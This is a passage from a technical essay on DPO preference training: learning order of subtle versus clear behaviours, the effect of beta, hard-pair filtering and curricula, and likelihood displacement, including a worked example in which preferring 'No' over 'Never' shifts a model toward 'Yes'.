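where the speed $k$ is the squared length of the difference vector, 16 for the clear behaviour and 1 for the subtle one. A ratio of 16 is not extreme. The two persona distances that Im and Li measured on Llama-3.1-8B would give speeds that differ by a factor of 13.

Multiplying both sides by $1+e^m$ and integrating from a margin of zero gives

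$$m + e^{m} = kt + 1.$$

| Time $t$ | Clear behaviour: margin | Clear behaviour: loss | Subtle behaviour: margin | Subtle behaviour: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.11 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 5.53 | 0.004 | 2.66 | 0.07 |

The subtle behaviour follows the same path as the clear one, but sixteen times more slowly, so it takes until $t=16$ to reach the margin that the clear behaviour had at $t=1$. If training continues that long, the subtle behaviour is only delayed, but if the developer stops at $t=1$, it never reaches that margin.

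The shrinking weights help the subtle behaviour, but not enough for it to catch up. At $t=1$, a pair for the clear behaviour has a weight of 0.07, compared with 0.39 for a pair for the subtle one, but the clear behaviour's margin is still growing 2.7 times as fast. The gap between the margins widens until about $t=10$, then narrows slightly towards a limit of $\log 16$, or about 2.77.

"Catching up" therefore has to mean passing a margin that matters, and that margin depends on the starting model. In the earlier composer example, the starting model was about 3,000 times ($e^8$) as likely to give the flat answer "In 1741" as the hedged one. With $\beta=0.1$, the two answers become equally likely at a margin of $0.1\times 8=0.8$. A behaviour with speed 16 reaches 0.8 at $t=0.13$, and one with speed 1 reaches it at $t=2.0$. If training stopped at $t=1$, the slower behaviour would have a positive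 margin, but the flat answer would still be more likely.

This calculation is an illustration, although the algebra is exact. Real pairs within a behaviour have different margins, and full training changes the vectors.

### When developers stop

Preference training is usually short. The recipes in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, train seven of eight models for one epoch and the eighth for two. Training for longer would always teach the subtle behaviour in the idealised case, but in practice it can lower a model's overall scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gave standard DPO a second epoch on UltraFeedback, and two of its evaluation scores fell, from 75.46 to 73.33 and from 71.15 to 68.36. Those scores do not measure behaviours separately, so a subtle behaviour could have kept improving while they fell.

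The average loss does not reliably show when a subtle behaviour has caught up. At $t=1$ in the example, the two losses average 0.28. The average would be the same if both behaviours had reached a margin of 1.12, so a developer who watches only the average cannot tell whether the two are progressing equally or one is far behind.

Even for overall quality, the loss can be a poor guide to when to stop training. In the training runs of *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses went with better win rates. Similarly, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, continued training can keep improving the direction of the weights even while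 the validation loss rises.

In the idealised equation, a higher learning rate can fully substitute for more steps, because doubling the rate makes every behaviour progress twice as fast and leaves their order unchanged. In real training, the rate can be raised only so far. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied the learning rate and $\beta$ across five Qwen3 models and rated the models' chat answers with Elo, a scale based on pairwise wins. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points. That is more than the 176 points that DPO added to the starting model, and the worst settings left the model rated lower than it was before DPO.

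The best learning rate also depended on the goal. The same 4-billion-parameter model scored best on chat benchmarks at a rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, but scored best on a group of tests covering science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction-following at a rate five times as high. Choosing a rate by chat quality alone can therefore worsen performance on other tests.

Mahadik and colleagues also compared each setting's final validation loss with its benchmark results. The rank correlation across all model sizes was only 0.10 to 0.18, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat results. This is partly because losses at different values of $\beta$ are not on the same scale, but the correlations were still inconsistent when the researchers compared learning rates at a fixed $\beta$.

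### How beta changes the gap

The constant $\beta$ affects catching up in several ways, because it appears in both the size of each update and the margin $m$. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses, then $m=\beta\Delta$. The model's answers depend on $\Delta$, but a pair's weight depends on $m$.

Suppose training has shifted the gap by 10 for some behaviour. With $\beta=0.01$, its pairs keep a weight of 0.48, almost the starting value, so they still get nearly their full share of each update. With $\beta=0.1$ the weight is 0.27, and with $\beta=1$ it is below 0.0001. For a related loss, *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) shows that a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient fall off faster for pairs the model already gets right and strengthens it for pairs the model gets wrong. Both effects should help a behaviour that the model learns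 more slowly.

A very small $\beta$ also slows all learning. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that lowering $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point only over part of the range. DPO's formula suggests this effect because $\beta$ scales the penalty for drifting. But the first gradients on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were also proportional to $\beta$, to within about 2%, and at the smallest values the model hardly moved. Its distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence per token, peaked at 0.83 with $\beta=0.002$ and fell to 0.54 with $\beta=0.01$.

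Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule. Suppose progress on a pair effectively ends once the slope of its loss with respect to $\Delta$, which has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, drops below some tolerance $\epsilon$. This tolerance stands for the combined effect of noise, a declining learning rate and a limited number of steps. Solving for the final shift gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\epsilon}-1\right)\quad\text{for }\beta>2\epsilon.$$

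Below $\beta=2\epsilon$, the slope is too small from the start and there is no shift. The shift is greatest near $\beta=4.6\epsilon$ and declines at higher $\beta$, because large margins stop the updates sooner. This model was fitted to experiments and is not a theorem about DPO.

The choice of $\beta$ could favour one behaviour in the idealised pair over the other. If training with $\beta=0.1$ reaches $t=1$, the clear behaviour shifts by $2.66/0.1=26.6$ and the subtle one by 4.4. Raising $\beta$ to 0.4 with the same learning rate and number of steps takes training to $t=16$, because the rescaled time is proportional to $\beta^2$. The clear behaviour's shift then falls to $5.53/0.4=13.8$, while the subtle one's rises to $2.66/0.4=6.7$.

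For a fixed number of steps, a behaviour shifts furthest when its margin ends at 2, where the derivative of $m/\beta$ is zero. To end there, the subtle behaviour needs a $\beta$ four times as large as the clear one does. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on the clear behaviour would therefore choose a value too small for the subtle one. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Kruzhilov notes that AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's updates, partly hides the dependence on $\beta$.

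However quickly the model learns a pair, if it starts out strongly favouring the rejected answer, it needs a large shift before its answer changes. Im and Li point out that when training stops with all margins below $\log 3$, as in their theorem, a pair cannot flip if the rejected answer began more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the preferred one. That limit is about 59,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and only 3 for $\beta=1$. The composer pair, with its ratio of 3,000, could therefore flip at $\beta=0.1$ but not at $\beta=1$.

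Kruzhilov also found two UltraFeedback runs that had almost the same validation loss, although one had moved about three times as far from the starting model as the other. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. One run used $\beta=0.01$, and the other used $\beta=0.02$ with half the learning rate. A developer comparing values of $\beta$ therefore needs to look at the shifts themselves, or at what the model writes.

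### Two behaviours that conflict

So far the subtle behaviour has been slow but has never lost ground. That changes if its difference vector points partly against the clear behaviour's. Keep $b_1=(4,0)$ and let $b_2=(-0.6,0.8)$, which still has length 1. The mean is $\bar b=(1.7,0.4)$, and the first-step gains are proportional to

$$\bar b\cdot b_1 = 6.8,\qquad \bar b\cdot b_2 = -1.02+0.32=-0.7.$$

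The first step makes the second behaviour worse than it was in the starting model. For any two behaviours with equal amounts of data, the condition for this follows from writing out the mean:

$$\bar b\cdot b_2=\tfrac12\big(b_1\cdot b_2+\lVert b_2\rVert^2\big)<0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \cos\theta<-\frac{\lVert b_2\rVert}{\lVert b_1\rVert},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine cannot be below −1, so only the behaviour with the shorter vector can lose ground. In the example the cosine is −0.6, well below the threshold of −0.25. With lengths of 4 and 1, any angle above about 104° is enough.

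The threshold moves when the behaviours have unequal amounts of data. If the clear behaviour has nine times as many pairs as the subtle one, the right-hand side becomes $-1/36$, and an angle of 92° is enough. Even a subtle behaviour can make a clear one worse if it has enough extra data.

This condition is exact for the first step of output-layer training on the persona task. When all the weights train, the same algebra applies to a small enough first step if each behaviour's average gradient replaces its difference vector. Whether two real behaviours conflict therefore depends on the angle between their gradients. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such interference in a language model. One step on a single pair raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the rejected one's. After one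 step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses had become less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. They measured probabilities rather than margins, so their results are not evidence of negative margins.

A bad first step need not be permanent. With the same simplification as before, the two margins obey

$$\frac{dm_1}{dt}=16\,\sigma(-m_1)-2.4\,\sigma(-m_2),\qquad \frac{dm_2}{dt}=\sigma(-m_2)-2.4\,\sigma(-m_1).$$

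In the numerical solution, the second margin falls to about −0.08 at $t=0.33$. By then the clear behaviour's weight has shrunk enough for the second margin to start recovering. It returns to zero at about $t=0.9$ and reaches 2.66 at about $t=29$, compared with $t=16$ when the vectors were perpendicular. If a developer stopped training at $t=0.5$, the second behaviour would be worse than in the starting model. By $t=4$ it would be better than in the starting model but still under-learned.

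The recovery is consistent with a theorem about logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear classifier. DPO with two possible answers and a trainable output layer is a form of logistic regression. Soudry and colleagues proved that if some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary, gradient descent eventually finds such weights, so every training margin becomes positive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the weights keep growing without limit while their direction slowly settles on the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary. The example meets the theorem's condition because weights along $(1,2)$ give positive dot products with both $b_1$ (4) and $b_2$ (1).

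The theorem guarantees recovery only in the limit of infinite training, and the direction converges very slowly. The theorem also applies only to a linear classifier with fixed hidden vectors.

### When more training cannot help

If the second vector is changed to $b_2=(-1,0)$, directly opposite the first, no set of weights gives both behaviours a positive margin. Training settles at margins of 1.72 for the clear behaviour and −0.43 for the subtle one, and the subtle behaviour stays worse than it began however long training runs. Recovery was possible before because the model could use the second coordinate to improve the subtle behaviour without giving up the clear one.

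Model capacity matters for the same reason. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with one adjustable number, $\theta$. The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second, the best one, less likely. The dataset contains 50 comparisons of the first response with the third and 5 of each other pair.

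If every label follows the true order, the 50 comparisons initially push $\theta$ up with a force of 25, while the comparisons that favour the best response push it down with a combined force of 7.5. After DPO, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the forces are 5 up and 15 down, and DPO raises the average reward. A larger model could satisfy all three preferences at once, but in this model the outcome depends on how often each comparison occurs.

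More capacity does not help when the labels contradict each other. If three quarters of raters prefer one answer to a question and a quarter prefer the other, the loss is lowest when the margin is $\log 3$, or 1.10, in the majority's favour, which makes the minority's margin −1.10. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked margins during DPO training on conflicting preferences and found that DPO did poorly on the minority's preferences. A model could satisfy both groups only if the prompt contained something to tell them apart.

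## The learning order of pairs in a general chat dataset

The persona experiments used one-word answers and a separate set of statements for each behaviour. In ordinary preference data, the answers can be several paragraphs long and the pairs are not labelled by the behaviour they teach. Gao and colleagues looked for a learning order in such data by tracking individual pairs.

### The same pairs come late in every run

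Write $m_t$ for a pair's reward margin after training step $t$. Their main measure, the learned step, is the point from which that margin stays above 0.4:

$$\text{learned step} = \min\{\,s : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for every } t > s\,\}.$$

Because the measure uses only the margin, it can't detect likelihood displacement. Gao and colleagues computed it only on held-out pairs, so no pair could look easy just because the model had trained on it early.

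The experiment used 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each model was trained ten times, on a different subset of the training data each time. The pairs' learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. The pairs were learned in much the same order across the 40 runs, even when the model changed.

This result extends the persona evidence to free-text answers. Models learn the pairs in a widely used chat dataset in a stable order, which does not depend on a researcher's choice of behaviours to compare. But Gao and colleagues did not label the pairs by behaviour, so the result does not show whether, for example, refusals were learned before hedges. They also did not measure the distance between hidden representations, which Im and Li's explanation relies on.

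Finding the learned step requires testing every pair after every update, so for whole datasets Gao and colleagues used validation loss, which takes less compute. They randomly split the data in half three times, trained a model on each half, and averaged each pair's loss over the three models that had not trained on it. For each of the four models studied, the correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93.

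### Why a pair might come late

A model learns a held-out pair only by training on other pairs. According to Im and Li's equation for the margins, it learns the pair early if much of the dataset pushes the pair's margin up, and late if few training pairs resemble it or if training pairs push its margin down.

Both of Gao and colleagues' measures therefore reflect how consistent a pair is with the rest of the mixture. Preference distinguishability is narrower, concerning only the contrast within one behaviour. If a dataset contains only a few pairs that reward hedging, a held-out hedging pair could be learned late even if its contrast were clear.

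The threshold of 0.4 also makes it harder for behaviours that depend on a short phrase to count as learned. Gao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ in their main experiments, so a margin of 0.4 means that the log-probability gap between the two responses has shifted by 40. Two long answers can reach that total through small changes to hundreds of tokens. In the composer pair from the opening example, the hedged answer overtakes the flat one after a shift of only 8. The margin would then be 0.08 and the loss 0.654, barely below the starting value of 0.693. The pair would still count as unlearned, even though the model had come to favour the right answer. This follows from the definitions and the example's invented numbers; Gao and colleagues did not test it.

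### Training on the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues next asked whether the late pairs are worth training on. They used four models that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet had preference training: Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained each one on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller dataset with better labels. For each combination they compared three training sets:

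- all pairs in random order, which is standard DPO
- all pairs sorted from low to high validation loss
- only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla), in random order

A reward model called ArmoRM then compared the trained models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

The models did better when they trained on the easier pairs. In the sorted runs, the win rate declined once training reached the hard pairs. Models trained on only the easy pairs did about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving the hard pairs out. On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues reported that including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. They had tuned the learning rate for standard DPO and reused it for the other two conditions, which should have favoured standard DPO.

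They then used Mistral-7B and the Argilla data to test three other explanations, starting with mislabelling. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but it is only weak evidence against a large minority of them being wrong. If a quarter were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong.

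A more selective test on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that ArmoRM flagged as wrong. Length-controlled win rates rose slightly, from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3. These gains depend on how accurately ArmoRM identifies wrong labels.

Another possibility was that the hard pairs are a distinct kind of data, so that a model moving on to them forgets what it learned from the easy ones. Gao and colleagues mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch of the sorted runs, so the model saw both kinds throughout, but this did not help. Neither raising nor lowering the learning rate removed or delayed the decline.

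These checks don't rule out an explanation based on the quality of the preferred responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and much less on that of the rejected response. If hard pairs tend to have poor preferred responses, removing those pairs improves the answers that the model learns to imitate, and the pairs' difficulty may not matter in itself.

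### Larger models can use more of the data

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test it, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs in order of difficulty, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used, and took its peak as the best share. This was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

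This fits the earlier example of a model with one adjustable number, which could not satisfy all its preferences at once. It also suggests that larger models would neglect fewer subtle behaviours, although the experiment did not sort pairs by behaviour. Even the 14-billion-parameter model did best without the hardest fifth of the pairs, which may have been too difficult for the model, badly labelled, or a mix of both. Many current models are far larger, and the trend may not continue in a straight line.

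Pairs that were easy for a smaller Qwen model were usually easy for a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved when trained using a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking, though slightly less than with its own.

### Selective DPO and what it discards

Gao and colleagues used the finding to develop Selective DPO, which ranks the pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest ones (half of them, for UltraFeedback) and trains on those from easy to hard. The six extra models used for the ranking each train on half of the data, which takes about as much compute as three more passes through the dataset.

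On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral's raw win rate was 28.9% with Selective DPO and 12.5% with standard DPO, while Llama-3's was 25.3% and 15.5%. Gao and colleagues report these percentage-point differences as a 9–16% gain. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama-3, and they acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also used results on the same 805 instructions to decide to keep half of the data, which may have made the method look slightly better than it is.

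To see what makes pairs hard, Gao and colleagues examined nine Argilla pairs, three at each of three levels of Mistral's validation loss. In the easiest pairs, the preferred answer is plain and correct, while the rejected one is written in a babbling, childlike voice full of giggles. A model can learn to avoid that voice without learning anything about the tasks.

Near the 60% mark, where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks require skill. One pair involves adding an 8-digit and a 15-digit number, and another involves translating Japanese into Filipino.

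In the hardest group, two of the three pairs appear to be mislabelled. In one, the user asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The preferred answer gushes about how much fun the World Cup would be, and the rejected one is "Yes." The two responses are easy to tell apart, but this pair rewards much the same style that the easiest pairs penalise, and the rest of the dataset pushes the model the other way. A high validation loss can therefore mean that a pair conflicts with the other data rather than that its distinction is subtle, and a developer may have good reason to remove such a pair.

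Filtering also removes correct pairs, however. Gao and colleagues tested the models on several other benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This table gives the scores before preference training, after standard DPO and after Selective DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Model | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: Selective | TruthfulQA: before | TruthfulQA: DPO | TruthfulQA: Selective |
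|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 | 43.1 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

All four models scored lower on maths after Selective DPO than after standard DPO, and three of them ended below their starting point. Mistral's score fell by far the most. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of hard maths pairs and partly to formatting, because the model often gave the right number in a conversational sentence that the scoring did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6, so the next 10% of pairs evidently contained much of what the model needed for this test.

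Of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring a subtle behaviour. Selective DPO raised every model's score on it, but three of the four gained one to two points less than they did with standard DPO. Mistral's best score, 57.2, came from training on 60% of the data. A strict filter may therefore leave truthfulness slightly under-learned, but the differences are small, and Qwen improved more with Selective DPO than with standard DPO.

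None of these tests measures hedging or refusal, so they do not show whether filtering removes subtle behaviours. A direct test would label the pairs by behaviour and count how many of each kind fall into the discarded half. Filtering would probably remove calibrated confidence, given how validation loss treats rare behaviours and short phrases.

### Evidence in favour of hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed each pair's reward margin with a preference-trained Llama-3 model, then used DPO to train a different model on the tenth of the pairs with the lowest margins. On four datasets, this matched or beat training on the full data, measured by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On UltraFeedback both gave 18.4%, and on Skywork the low-margin tenth gave 20.6%,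 compared with 18.1% for the full data.

Difficulty itself had a modest effect. Training on the hard tenth of the data gave scores 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random tenth. On Skywork, the random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the hard tenth's gain over the full dataset came from training on less data.

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a small margin $m$ give stronger updates because their weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is larger. But they measured the margins with the model used to select pairs. In the model they then trained, all pairs start with equal weight, so their argument does not explain the result.

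They also trained reward models on the selected pairs and reported accuracy by category. Models trained on the hard tenth beat those trained on the full data on safety for all four datasets, and on "Chat-Hard", a category of trick questions and subtly different answers, for three. They did worse on reasoning for all four. The largest drop was on Skywork, from 83.5% to 61.4%, but this was mostly due to the smaller amount of data rather than its difficulty, since a random tenth reached only 63.4%.

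Qi and colleagues' comparison with Gao and colleagues does not resolve the disagreement. They cite that paper for their baseline, but they describe the baseline as choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, and Selective DPO does not work that way. The two studies also select different pairs, because one computes losses with models trained on half of the same dataset and the other uses a model aligned beforehand. Pang and colleagues, who define hard pairs by a small score gap, take a position in between. They argue that such pairs train worse under plain DPO, but that discarding them loses useful signal. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, call the findings in this area contradictory.

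### Hard prompts and close answers

A single difficulty score cannot distinguish a complicated question from a close choice between two answers. Li and colleagues measured the two separately in their 2026 paper, mentioned earlier with the persona evidence.

For the prompt, they had the starting model write ten answers $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(10)}$ and computed each answer's perplexity under a second language model, Llama-2-7B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of $L$ tokens it is

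$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

They defined input complexity (IC) as the spread of those ten values, and output ambiguity (OA) as the inverse of the score gap, using GPT-4's scores $S$:

$$\text{IC}(x)=\text{standard deviation of }\text{PPL}(y^{(i)}\mid x),\qquad \text{OA}=\frac{1}{|S(y_w)-S(y_l)|+0.01}.$$

Both measures are fixed before preference training, so they are better suited than validation loss to testing Im and Li's claim. They are also nearly uncorrelated with each other (0.14 on UltraFeedback). In a check on 300 prompts, input complexity had a rank correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings of difficulty. Its average was highest for reasoning and coding prompts, at 12.8, but it was also 9.7 for creative-writing prompts and only 5.3 for simple factual ones, so the measure reflects open-endedness as well as difficulty.

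Li and colleagues divided each measure into thirds, which gave a grid of nine cells. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B-SFT, on UltraFeedback in four different orders, each with three equal stages:

- IC-First went from simple to complex prompts.
- OA-First went from clear to close answers.
- Diagonal increased both kinds of difficulty together.
- Random used no order.

They measured each trained model's win rate against the starting model in every cell. The table shows the IC-First win rate minus the OA-First win rate, in percentage points:

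| | Close answers | Medium gap | Clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | −4.8 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medium prompts | −3.9 | +0.8 | +4.2 |
| Complex prompts | −1.2 | +6.5 | +8.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of difficulty need separate schedules. A simpler reading is that each order did best on whatever the model saw last. IC-First, which ends with complex prompts, leads on most of them, and OA-First, which ends with close answers, leads on all of them. The results are nearly even in the cell that both orders leave until last and in the cell that both take first. On this reading, the grid shows an effect of recent training and gives little information about which skill a model acquires first.

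Li and colleagues describe how the loss on complex prompts and on close answers fell under IC-First and OA-First, but they don't describe the loss curves under random order. Standard DPO uses random order, so those curves would have been the most direct test of whether a model naturally learns close pairs later.

To see which parts of the network each kind of pair changes, they computed the share of the gradient that falls in the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, which they associate with representing the prompt. The share was 0.62 to 0.68 for complex prompts and 0.32 to 0.35 for simple prompts with close answers, so training on the simple pairs mostly changed the later layers. Input complexity accounted for 72.3% of the variation in this share and output ambiguity for 8.1%.

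If the two kinds of difficulty affect different layers, they may interfere with each other less than two behaviours that need the same weights would. But the share measures where an update goes, not how fast the loss falls, so it does not establish a learning order either.

### DECOPO's two-phase trajectory

Li and colleagues built a training method on these results, called DECOPO (Decoupled Pacing Optimization). It keeps two limits, $\lambda_{\text{IC}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{OA}}$, which both start at 1. A pair takes part in training only if its prompt's third (1, 2 or 3) is no higher than the first limit and its answers' third is no higher than the second. After each epoch, both limits rise according to a "mastery" score $M$:

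$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(3,\ \lambda + 0.3\,(1+M)\big),\qquad M=\frac{1}{1+\text{average DPO loss}}.$$

The prompt limit uses the average loss on pairs with the clearest score gaps, and the answer limit uses the average loss on pairs with the simplest prompts. Each score is meant to isolate one kind of difficulty by keeping the other low. DECOPO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the two have drifted far enough apart.

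In the experiments, the prompt limit rose from 1.0 to 2.4 during the first 30% of training while the answer limit rose slowly, and later the pattern reversed. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to understand prompts before it learns to tell similar answers apart.

The trajectory arose under DECOPO's schedule, which starts with the easiest cell and controls when the model sees the others, so it does not show what a model learns first when all pairs are available. The prompt limit rises faster exactly when the loss on clear-gap pairs is lower than the loss on simple prompts. Faster learning from clear contrasts would produce this difference in loss even if understanding of prompts played no part, so the pattern is at least as compatible with Im and Li's account.

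The published rule does not fit the reported numbers, either. $M$ cannot exceed 1, so a limit can rise by at most 0.6 per epoch. Training lasted three epochs, and the first update came only after 30% of it. Taken literally, the rule would not have admitted the hardest third of prompts or answers by the end of training. The experiments must have used some other rule, which makes the trajectory harder to interpret.

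DECOPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.3%, compared with 40.2% for Diagonal and 35.8% for standard DPO. Training on the easier half of the data, following Gao and colleagues, gave 38.1%, and combining that filter with DECOPO gave 43.1%. DECOPO also improved on standard DPO in all eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, with the largest gain in reasoning (6.50 to 7.55). The categories are subjects such as writing and maths, so the scores do not measure changes in hedging or refusal.

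### Leaving the hard pairs until last

DECOPO is a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy examples to hard ones. Selective DPO discards the hard pairs, but most curricula train on them last. Curri-DPO (2024) ranks four responses to each prompt and trains in three stages, starting with the best response against the worst and ending with the best against the second best. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference model for the next.

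Changing the reference affects the learning order because it resets every margin to zero and every weight to one half. In the later stages, the hard pairs then get full weight, and the easy pairs are no longer there to compete with them.

*2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) added prompt difficulty to this scheme and compared four orders for working through the grid. The two orders that increased both difficulties together scored 7.68 and 7.71 on MT-Bench, while the two that finished one dimension first scored 7.55 and 7.52. The best order with a fixed reference model scored 7.40, and training on the same kinds of pairs in a shuffled pool scored 6.91. Order therefore made a difference in this study even with a fixed reference model, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it mattered little once the hard pairs were removed.

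Li and Zhang's paper shares an author with the DECOPO paper and uses the same kind of starting model. Its best diagonal order scored slightly higher than DECOPO's 7.66, but the scores are not strictly comparable because Li and Zhang used a smaller set of UltraFeedback prompts, with three pairs for each. Still, the advantage of separate schedules over a diagonal one is no larger than the difference between the two papers' results.

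Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) give the most detailed results by category in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with three models whose safety training others had removed, so that the models had to learn safe behaviour afresh. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had each model answer the prompts before training and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe response. The closer the answer was to the unsafe response, the harder they ranked the pair.

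The Staged-Competence method divides the ranked pairs into three stages and changes the reference model between stages. Within a stage, it draws each batch from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. The models almost never refused harmless requests.

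Simply sorting the pairs from easy to hard gave an average of 19.3%, and Curri-DPO gave 19.1%. An expanding pool with one stage and a fixed reference gave 13.9%, so the pool accounts for most of the improvement. Easy pairs stay in the pool throughout while hard ones join late, so the model sees the easy pairs more often. The pool resembles a mild form of Gao and colleagues' filter, in which the model trains less on the hard pairs instead of not at all.

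Kumar and colleagues also sorted the requests by type of harm. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. Harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% on these rare types and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the more common ones. The rare types improved by more percentage points, but the curriculum cut both rates by about three quarters. All of the pairs favour a safe response over an unsafe one, whatever the type of harm, so the results show safe behaviour spreading to topics with little training data. This is an easier problem than protecting a second, subtler behaviour in the same mixture.

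## Pairs whose preferred and rejected answers are nearly alike

When the two answers in a pair are nearly alike, DPO can weaken the behaviour that the pair should teach. The cause is often likelihood displacement, as in run B of the composer example, where both answers lost probability while the loss improved. This is a worse problem than slow training or added noise, though discarding hard pairs or saving them for last makes sense if they cause either of those.

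### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "Never", "No" or "Yes", and a preference pair favours "No" over "Never". Each word's score is the dot product of the model's hidden vector and the word's output vector. For simplicity, let every vector be a single number on a scale from refusing to agreeing, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If training can change only the hidden vector, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. This is $-1-(-2)=+1$, the direction of "Yes".

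With $\beta=0.1$, moving the hidden vector from −1 to +1 has this effect:

| | "Never" (rejected) | "No" (preferred) | "Yes" | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0 | 0.693 |
| After | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 0.2 | 0.598 |

Training lowered the loss and made "No" more likely than "Never", but the model went from refusing 96% of the time to agreeing 84% of the time.

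Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models in 2024. They trained on one persona statement at a time, with one-word answers, for 100 steps. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They call such a shift catastrophic because probability moves to words that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

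Displacement can also be benign. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained probability. Im and Li's persona task used the same two answers, and a similar fall would not have appeared in their loss curves.

For a single pair of one-word answers, Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred word does worse the more its output vector overlaps with the rejected word's. Other words gain most when their vectors point along the difference between those two vectors. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" measured 0.16 along the "No" vector and 3.14 at right angles to it, so training pushed mostly in directions unrelated to "No".

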